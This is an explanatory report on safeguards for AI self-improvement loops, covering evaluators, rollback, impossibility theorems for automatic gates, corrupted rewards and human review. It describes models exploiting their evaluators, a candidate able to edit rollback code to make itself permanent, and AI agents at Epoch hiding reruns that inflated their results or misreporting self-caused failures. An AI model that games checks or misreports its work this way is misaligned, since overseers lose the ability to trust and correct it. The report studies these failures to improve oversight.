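OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes add an early test phase with volunteers, and announce even small updates. Its first account also said it was changing its use of feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. All of these changes except the last rely on evidence other than user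 ratings.

### Steering the loop or choosing an earlier version

When a loop starts getting worse, a designer can try to correct it or return to the best version so far. Cagan, Fard and colleagues compared these options at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026). Their system, Pythia, rewrites its own prompt for detecting a symptom in doctors' notes. It used Llama 3.1 70B, started from just the symptom's name and ran for seven iterations. The researchers used half of 400 clinician-labelled notes for development and the other half for validation.

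Pythia became unstable, especially for the rarest symptom, brain fog after Covid, which appeared in 3% of the notes. The share of true cases it found in the validation notes swung between 100% and zero. In two iterations it found none, but its accuracy was still at least 95% because almost every note was negative. Changing the prompt to reduce false alarms made it miss real cases, and changing it again to catch those cases brought the false alarms back.

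The team tried two remedies. A guiding agent told the system to change direction whenever results failed to improve. A selector agent chose the prompt with the best development score after all seven iterations. The table shows validation F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when a prompt finds most true cases with few false alarms.

| Symptom | Share of notes | First iteration | Last iteration | Guiding agent | Selector agent | Best iteration in hindsight |
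|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Choosing an earlier version outperformed steering on two symptoms and matched it on the third. For brain fog, the guiding agent reached the highest development score, 0.47, with a prompt that scored zero on the validation notes. A summary on the group's website, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), says that steering made the swings worse, but the paper reports that steering reduced them on the development notes and increased overfitting.

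The evidence is weak, though. With 3% prevalence, each half of the data contains about six cases of brain fog, so a single note changes the detection rate by about 17 percentage points. The selector also picked the first iteration for all three symptoms, so stopping after one iteration would have done just as well. Selection prevented the damage from later iterations, but it missed a better prompt for brain fog because the development score was so unreliable.

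Pythia already rolled back when a prompt scored lower than the previous one, and it used the failed prompt as an example of what to avoid. As Cagan and colleagues describe it, the rule compares each prompt only with the one from the previous iteration. Suppose the first prompt scores 0.50 and the second 0.30. The system returns to the first and writes a third, which scores 0.35. Because the third beats the second, the system continues from the third, although the first was better. Comparing each new prompt with the best one so far would prevent this, as long as the scores are accurate enough to identify the best.

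### Searching with unreliable answers

In theory, a search with unreliable tests benefits from being able to undo earlier decisions. Suppose engineers have 1,024 saved versions and want to know which one introduced a fault. If the tests are always right, they can find that version in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding half of the remaining range. If each test is right only 80% of the time and they never revisit a decision, their chance of finding it is 11%, because all ten results must be right.

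Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, analysed a search that can correct itself. At each step, the search first retests both ends of its current range to check that the target lies between them. If a test contradicts this, it returns to the previous, larger range. Otherwise, it tests the middle and continues. When only one possibility remains, the search keeps checking it, and each contradiction cancels one earlier confirmation.

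A wrong turn then uses up about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. If each step goes in the right direction two thirds of the time, the search gains an average of one step for every three it takes. It needs a net gain of ten steps to narrow 1,024 versions down to one, and after about 65 steps it has about a 95% chance of having made that gain. More generally, the number of steps grows in proportion to log(N/Q), where N is the number of possibilities and Q is the acceptable chance of failure. For a fixed Q, the number of steps grows at the same rate as it would without errors.

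Repeating every test and taking the majority also works, but the number of tests grows slightly faster, in proportion to log N × log(log N/Q). The difference matters only for large searches. In this example, repeating each of the ten tests 15 times takes 150 tests and has a 96% chance of success. The backtracking search would probably need more than 150, since each of its steps can take several tests.

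Feige and colleagues also studied how to find the best of many items using unreliable comparisons, the problem a designer faces when choosing among saved versions. One of their methods is a knockout tournament that compares each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. For 64 versions this takes 177 comparisons, whereas comparing the pairs in every round eleven times, as in the final, would take 693.

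The results assume that errors are independent and that each answer is right with a probability above some fixed level greater than one half, though this probability can vary from test to test. Independence is harder to satisfy in an improvement loop. If a weak test suite misses a bug, it will miss it on every repeat, so the search will return to the same question, get the same wrong answer and settle on the wrong version. Stepping back, like repeated measurement, therefore protects only against random errors.

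Mistaken rollbacks must also be easy to undo. In the search by Feige and colleagues, a mistaken step back loses only a little time, because the search can return to where it was. The setback is much larger in a search that discards the version it leaves, like the re-evaluating algorithm that Antipov and Doerr studied. A loop should therefore keep the version it reverts from, marked as suspect, in case the alarm was false.

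### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old version does not undo what an agent has already done outside the system, such as sending an email, deleting a customer's file or publishing a package. Nakajima notes that ActiveGraph records such actions but does not reverse them. Its replays use the recorded response, so they don't send the email again. Similarly, when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, users had already received its advice.

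A rollback also can't make outsiders forget leaked private data, or make hidden test questions secret again once they have entered a model's training data. Removing information can even expose it. Pu and colleagues cite an attack that recovers deleted training data by comparing a model's outputs before and after the deletion. The operator may also have to revoke passwords and stop tasks that the bad version started, since those tasks can continue after the version is gone. A rollback doesn't recover the computing time, expert labels or fresh audit data that the loop has used.

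The loop may also repeat its mistake, because a rollback doesn't change the proposer or the evaluator. Separate runs of the cache-policy search, for example, found the same exploit. Operators should repair the evaluator before restarting the loop, then watch whether the fault returns.

A rollback also needs a trigger, and the evaluator that approved a bad change is a poor one. In the cache-policy search, a trigger that watched the score would never have reversed the exploit, and if someone had restored the genuine policy by hand, it would have registered a five-point drop and brought the exploit back. The trigger therefore needs a signal the loop is not optimizing, such as a sealed audit, a direct measurement of memory use or user complaints. Pu and colleagues recommend keeping the authority to restore earlier versions outside anything a candidate can modify, because a candidate that can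 edit the rollback code or delete the saved versions can make itself permanent.

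## When are these safeguards justified if there is no reliable verifier?

Most of the safeguards described so far judge a candidate on further evidence, which can also be misleading. A reliable verifier would avoid this problem because its error rates stay low on everything the proposer can produce. But no automatic test can be right about every possible program, and tests of open-ended work such as research or design are often wrong in practice. Designers therefore have to decide whether a loop is worth running, and with which safeguards, based on how often the proposer finds real improvements, how often the checks fail, and how much harm a bad change does before someone undoes it.

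### A candidate that no test can judge correctly

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an automatic gate could accept every real improvement and nothing else. It treats the incumbent, the candidate and the gate as computer programs. The gate takes the other two as input and always stops and outputs "accept" or "reject". In the main proof, a program's true performance is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

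Suppose the incumbent scores 0. The candidate runs the gate on the incumbent and on its own code, then does the opposite of what the gate expects. If the gate accepts it, the candidate outputs 0, so it is no improvement and the gate has made a false acceptance. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so it is an improvement and the gate has made a false rejection. The candidate is good if rejected and bad if accepted, and the gate is wrong either way. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this.)

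This is close to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always decide a non-trivial question about how other programs behave. Moser and colleagues show that an easier task is also impossible. Suppose the gate only has to return one improvement whenever the proposer offers any, rather than judge every candidate. Some proposer will still make it fail, even if the gate can read the proposer's code.

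Randomizing the gate doesn't help. Suppose a randomized gate gave the wrong answer at most a third of the time on every pair of programs. A deterministic program could then go through all the gate's possible coin tosses, calculate the chance of acceptance, and accept whenever that chance was at least one half. This program would never be wrong, but the first proof shows that no such program exists.

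Keeping the gate's code secret has some practical value, because a proposer needs the code to deliberately build a candidate that the gate misjudges. But such a candidate exists even if no one can find it, so a hidden gate still can't be right about every program. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones.

### What a time limit recovers

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by narrowing the question. In their version, a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and the proposer offers a fixed number of candidates. The gate can run every candidate up to the step limit and return one that beats the incumbent, if any does. The self-referring candidate can no longer defeat the gate, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes longer than the limit, so it times out and scores 0.

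The gate then always measures performance within the time limit correctly, but it doesn't measure anything that happens later. Moser and colleagues show that this gap alone can make a system worse with every update. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks and a time limit, but the designers care only about right answers, however long they take.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Benchmark score | True score |
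|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right, slow | Right, slow | Right, slow | Right, slow | 0 | 4 |
| Second | Right, fast | Right, slow | Right, slow | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Third | Right, fast | Right, fast | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

The first version solves every task but always exceeds the time limit, so its benchmark score is 0. Each update makes one answer fast enough to count and breaks another that was too slow to count. With 100 tasks, 50 such updates would raise the benchmark score from 0 to 50 while the true score fell from 100 to 50.

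This example has no noise, and no candidate exploits the gate. A strict significance test would accept both updates because their gains on the benchmark are real. Pu and colleagues cite a similar case from practice, a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which acceptance scores rose while correctness measured outside the loop declined.

A designer can expose this decline by occasionally rerunning old and new versions with a much longer time limit, because correct but slow answers then count. Nobody knows how fast such a decline can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

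### Requiring a proof

A gate can easily avoid false acceptances by rejecting every change, or false rejections by accepting every change. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a more useful design that guards only against false acceptances. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, a formal measure of how well it achieves its goals. If the proof system is sound, the machine never adopts a rewrite that doesn't raise its expected utility.

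The drawback is that the machine misses infinitely many real improvements. With the simple score used above, proving an improvement means proving that the incumbent never outputs 1. If the incumbent runs forever without an answer, running it can never establish this, and no fixed proof system can prove every true statement of this kind.

In practice, the harder requirement is probably a formal definition of true performance. Nobody has a formal definition of a good scientific paper, for example. A proof about the wrong definition doesn't help. If the formal score leaves out the memory limit, one could prove that a cache policy scores higher by keeping every entry. Proofs are more promising for narrow changes, such as replacing a function with a faster one and proving that both always return the same result. The proposer can then supply the proof, and the gate only has to check it.

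### When the reward itself is corrupt

The proofs above concern programs whose behaviour a gate can't fully predict. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what an agent can learn when the reward it observes differs from the true reward. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game collected a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

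In their model, an agent moves between states that each have a true reward between 0 and 1, but it sees only an observed reward, which a fault may have changed. If there is no limit on these faults, every possible world has a counterpart that looks identical to the agent. A state worth 0.9 in one world is worth 0.1 in the other, and the faults differ so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore acts the same way in both, and its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a high average in one means a low average in the other.

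Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows which world it is in. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Limiting the faults is not enough alone. The team considered worlds with at most two corrupt states and many high-reward states, where the agent could move freely between states. An agent that maximized the observed reward could still have nearly the maximum regret, 0.99 per step when 100 states were open to corruption. An agent that treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward could have the same regret, because it couldn't tell which states were corrupt.

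An agent ordinarily learns a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false one. It can avoid this problem if it can also observe the reward from other states. If at most q states give corrupt observations and the agent can check each reward from more than 2q states, a majority of the observations must be correct. Observing the reward from one state known to be safe is also enough.

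An improvement loop has a similar problem when a candidate edits the harness that scores it. If engineers score the candidate under three separately stored harnesses, and at most one is corrupt, the majority verdict is right. This assumes, as Everitt and colleagues do explicitly, that corruption depends on where an observation is made and not on what it is about. A blind spot shared by all three harnesses would violate that assumption.

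They also analyse quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among options with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. If a share c of all states is corrupt, the average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √c)².

This is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 10%. The bound also requires that many states have high true rewards. A loop that picks at random among its top scorers could benefit in the same way if exploits are rare among them. But exploits may not be rare there after a long search, as the cache-policy project found.

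### From worst cases to expected value

These theorems show that every gate has a candidate it misjudges, but not how often a proposer will produce one. Moser and colleagues note that their results don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings. Ordinary candidates don't run the gate's code to contradict it, and ordinary evaluators rarely rank everything backwards, as they would in one of the mirror worlds. Rad and colleagues' model, for instance, kept improving when its evaluator passed 70% of bad answers. But a search that selects for high scores also selects for the evaluator's mistakes, so the designer needs to estimate how often those mistakes occur and how much harm they do.

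A simple model puts these together. The expected value of one proposal is

b × s × G − (1 − b) × f × L − C

where

- b is the share of proposals that are real improvements,
- s is the chance that the loop accepts an improvement,
- f is the chance that it accepts a bad change,
- G is the average gain from an accepted improvement,
- L is the average harm from an accepted bad change, and
- C is the cost of generating and checking a proposal, in the same units as G and L.

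The table compares a few arrangements using the earlier example, in which 5% of proposals are improvements and the evaluator passes 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The comparison sets G and L to 1 and omits C for now. The independent second check passes 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. The other second check shares the first one's errors, so it passes 80% of the bad proposals that the first check accepted. Rollback recovers 60% of the harm. All the numbers are illustrative.

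| Arrangement | Gain | Harm | Net per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.040 | 0.095 | −0.055 |
| Independent second check | 0.032 | 0.019 | +0.013 |
| Second check with shared errors | 0.032 | 0.076 | −0.044 |
| One check and rollback | 0.040 | 0.038 | +0.002 |
| Independent second check and rollback | 0.032 | 0.008 | +0.024 |

The check with shared errors reduces the loss only because it rejects a fifth of all accepted changes. Rejecting a fifth of them at random would reduce the loss by the same amount, and rejecting all of them would reduce it further. Rollback alone produces a very small net gain, which would disappear if it also discarded 5% of the improvements.

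The second check examines only the 135 candidates in every 1,000 that pass the first. If stopping the loop is an option, each check must use resources worth less than about 0.10 of an improvement, even if the rest of the loop uses none, because the protected loop gains only 0.013 per proposal compared with stopping. If the loop has to run anyway, the limit rises to about 0.50, because the second check raises the loop's value by 0.068 per proposal. The lower limit is a real constraint, since confirming gains in the SGM experiments multiplied the number of evaluations by 3.2 to 8.9.

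The value of a safeguard also changes as the loop uses up the easy improvements. With one check, the loop breaks even when about 11% of proposals are improvements. The independent second check lowers this to 3%, and adding rollback lowers it to 1.2%. If more than a third of proposals are improvements, the second check makes the result worse even if running it takes no resources, because it loses more by rejecting improvements than it gains by preventing harm. A loop might therefore do well without the second check at first, need it later, and eventually have to stop.

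The average harm L is usually the hardest number to estimate. If most bad changes have no effect, L may be below 0.42, the break-even level calculated earlier for the loop with one check. This may be why Sun and colleagues' simplest acceptance rule finished as high as REUSE on one task despite 75 false acceptances. If bad changes can leak data or break a service, L may be many times larger than G.

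### Narrowing the loop, asking a person, or stopping

A designer can also reduce the harm by limiting what the loop may change. Suppose engineers let it adjust only a few numerical settings, and this halves the average gain but cuts the average harm to a tenth. With the original single check, the loop then gains 0.02 and loses 0.0095 per proposal, a net of about +0.011. That is nearly as good as adding an independent second check, and it requires no new evaluator.

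Moser and colleagues suggest going further and using update languages in which a program can always compute a change's effect on the score. For example, a loop might combine only rewriting steps that engineers have already proved leave a program's output unchanged, so only its speed can change. However, the loop can't find improvements outside those limits. Restricting changes this way suits systems in which a few components account for most of the possible gain.

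If a person approves changes instead of an automatic gate, the theorems don't apply, because Moser and colleagues' gates are programs. People can still misjudge changes, as OpenAI's staff did when they approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of the improvements that reach them and 30% of the bad changes. The net value is then +0.0075 per proposal before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time. With 135 reviews per 1,000 proposals, reviewing is worthwhile only if each review costs less than about 6% of the value of an improvement.

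Reviewing takes much less work after the independent second check, which leaves only 51 candidates per 1,000. If the reviewer's errors are independent too, the net value rises to +0.023, and review is justified as long as each one costs no more than about 45% of the value of an improvement. A designer can reduce the work further by sending human reviewers only the changes that could do the most harm, such as edits to the scoring code.

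Reviewers also need to see more than the loop's own account of a change. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that both models struggled and then reran nearly identical training runs, so lucky results made their methods look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A reviewer who relied on the write-ups would have overestimated both methods.

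Epoch's researchers caught the inflated results, but they had to check each one. By a generous estimate, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had published. This fell to 15% when the team counted only the legitimate part of the gain and accounted for slower training. This kind of review can work, but it takes up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

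Stopping has a value of zero in the model, and the system keeps its existing improvements. Stopping is the right choice if every arrangement within budget has a negative expected value. It is also reasonable when the designer can't tell whether the value is positive and the possible harm is large. If the existing system is getting worse for other reasons, such as changes in the software it depends on, stopping also leads to losses, and a loop with a slightly negative value may still be preferable.

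### Irreversible harm and rare large losses

The benefit of rollback depends on how quickly someone finds a bad change and how much of the harm stops when it is removed. In the earlier audit example, a persistent fault goes undetected for about 13 rounds on average. If it would otherwise have stayed in use for 33 rounds and done equal harm in each, rollback prevents roughly 60% of the harm. Rollback does not help with an email the system has already sent or a customer's file it has already deleted.

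Average harm can also come mostly from a small chance of a very large loss, which a trial may not reveal. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 accepted bad changes do harm of only 0.1 each, but the remaining one destroys a database, a loss of 1,000, so the average harm is 1.1. In 1,000 proposals, the loop with one check accepts about 40 improvements and 95 bad changes, for an expected net loss of about 64. But there is a 91% chance that none of the 95 destroys the database, in which case the loop gains about 30 and the operator sees a successful trial.

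A longer trial is impractical. An operator would need about 3,000 accepted bad changes, or some 31,500 proposals, to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare loss at least once, and the database would probably be lost by then.

The independent second check makes the expected value positive, at about +11 per 1,000 proposals. Over 10,000 proposals, though, the loop would still have a 17% chance of destroying the database, compared with 61% without the check. An organization that could absorb the loss might accept this risk, since it would come out ahead on average over many such loops. If the loss would put the organization out of business, there would be no later gains to make up for it, so the designer should limit the chance of the loss directly, even when the expected value is positive.

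Restricting access is usually the best protection here. If the loop works on a copy of the database and has no password for the original, a bad change can't destroy the original, however wrong the evaluator is. If its task includes irreversible actions, a person can approve those while the loop makes its other changes automatically.

### Do safeguards only add more unverified judgement?

If no evaluator is reliable, adding a second evaluator, an auditor or a rollback trigger only adds more guesses when these checks have no new information. The second check with shared errors left the loop losing 0.044 per proposal, and Guo and colleagues proved that no analysis can separate good candidates from bad ones if both produce the same evidence.

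However, a check can be useful even if it is much less accurate than a reliable verifier. In the example, a second check that passes 80% of improvements makes the loop beneficial overall as long as it passes fewer than 34% of the bad changes that the first check accepted. The check also only has to work on the candidates that this loop produces, whereas the theorems concern every possible program.

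The designer needs some evidence from outside the loop that the check is this good. Experts could judge a random sample of 71 candidates that passed the first check, of which about 50 would be bad. If the second check passes ten of those 50, the true rate at which it passes bad candidates is probably below 32% (a 95% upper bound), which is just good enough. The other 21 candidates give a rougher estimate of how often it rejects improvements. Judging 71 candidates takes experts a lot of work, but far less than judging every candidate.

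Outside evidence can also be a direct measurement, such as the memory count that exposed the cache policies, or a later result, such as whether customers return a product. Some safeguards don't require judging quality. A spending limit, a saved copy of the old version and a withheld password work the same way whether the candidate is good or bad.

If nobody can obtain any such evidence, the objection stands. The designer can't tell the second row of the table from the third, and more checks of the same kind won't show which one applies. The designer can then only narrow the loop's scope until its mistakes hardly matter, or stop it.

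### When safeguards give false confidence

A weak safeguard can do more harm than none if it encourages people to take larger risks. Suppose an operator would run 1,000 proposals with one check, at an expected loss of 55. The operator adds a second check, believes it is independent, and runs 5,000 proposals because each one now seems to gain 0.013. If the checks actually share errors, the expected loss is 220. The second check does more harm than good here if it leads the operator to run more than 1,250 proposals. The same can happen if people review fewer changes themselves, or give the loop wider permissions, because an audit keeps passing.

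The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that could easily have misled its users this way. The Center and Scale Labs run a benchmark of real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and 3D models, in which people decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center built the judge to open the files and make the same decision. Using four earlier AI systems, the Center adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%, then tested the judge on two newer models.

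| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems (used to set the threshold) | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the human decisions were correct, these figures limit what the judge's error rates could have been. On the earlier systems, it passed at most about 3% of unacceptable work. On GPT-5.5's projects, it passed at least 12% of unacceptable work, even if it passed everything that people accepted. If G and L are equal, adopting everything the judge passed would lose at least 0.054 per GPT-5.5 project and 0.021 per Opus 4.8 project. The judge had looked well calibrated because it matched an average on older systems, but that match was weak evidence of its accuracy on newer ones.

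In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude and malformed 3D model. Discovering that the picture wasn't rendered from the 3D model requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, and AI agents are still poor at this kind of computer use. The AI judge therefore tended to have the same weaknesses as the models it graded.

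It still ranked models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with human results. That is useful for tracking overall progress, but a loop has to compare candidates that differ much less than successive models do. The Center also reports that results improved when a separate critic agent reviewed each project and the worker revised it. So a model's judgement can help find faults to fix, even where it is too unreliable for deciding what to adopt.

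Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work give further reason for caution about open-ended tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An improvement loop that relied on such a diagnosis would try to fix a weakness the models didn't have.

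*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models and four others also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Stronger models may still favor their own output when acting as judges, a bias described earlier. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse (Tech Times, *When AI Grades AI*, 2026). Upgrading the judge along with the proposer could therefore leave the bias in place while making the reviews more persuasive.

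To guard against false confidence, an operator can fix the number of proposals and the loop's permissions before adding a safeguard. The operator can then extend them only after an outside sample shows that accepted changes do more good than harm. For open-ended work, the people judging that sample should not see the automated verdicts first, because seeing them could make the judges more lenient, as happened with Hu and colleagues' model verifiers.
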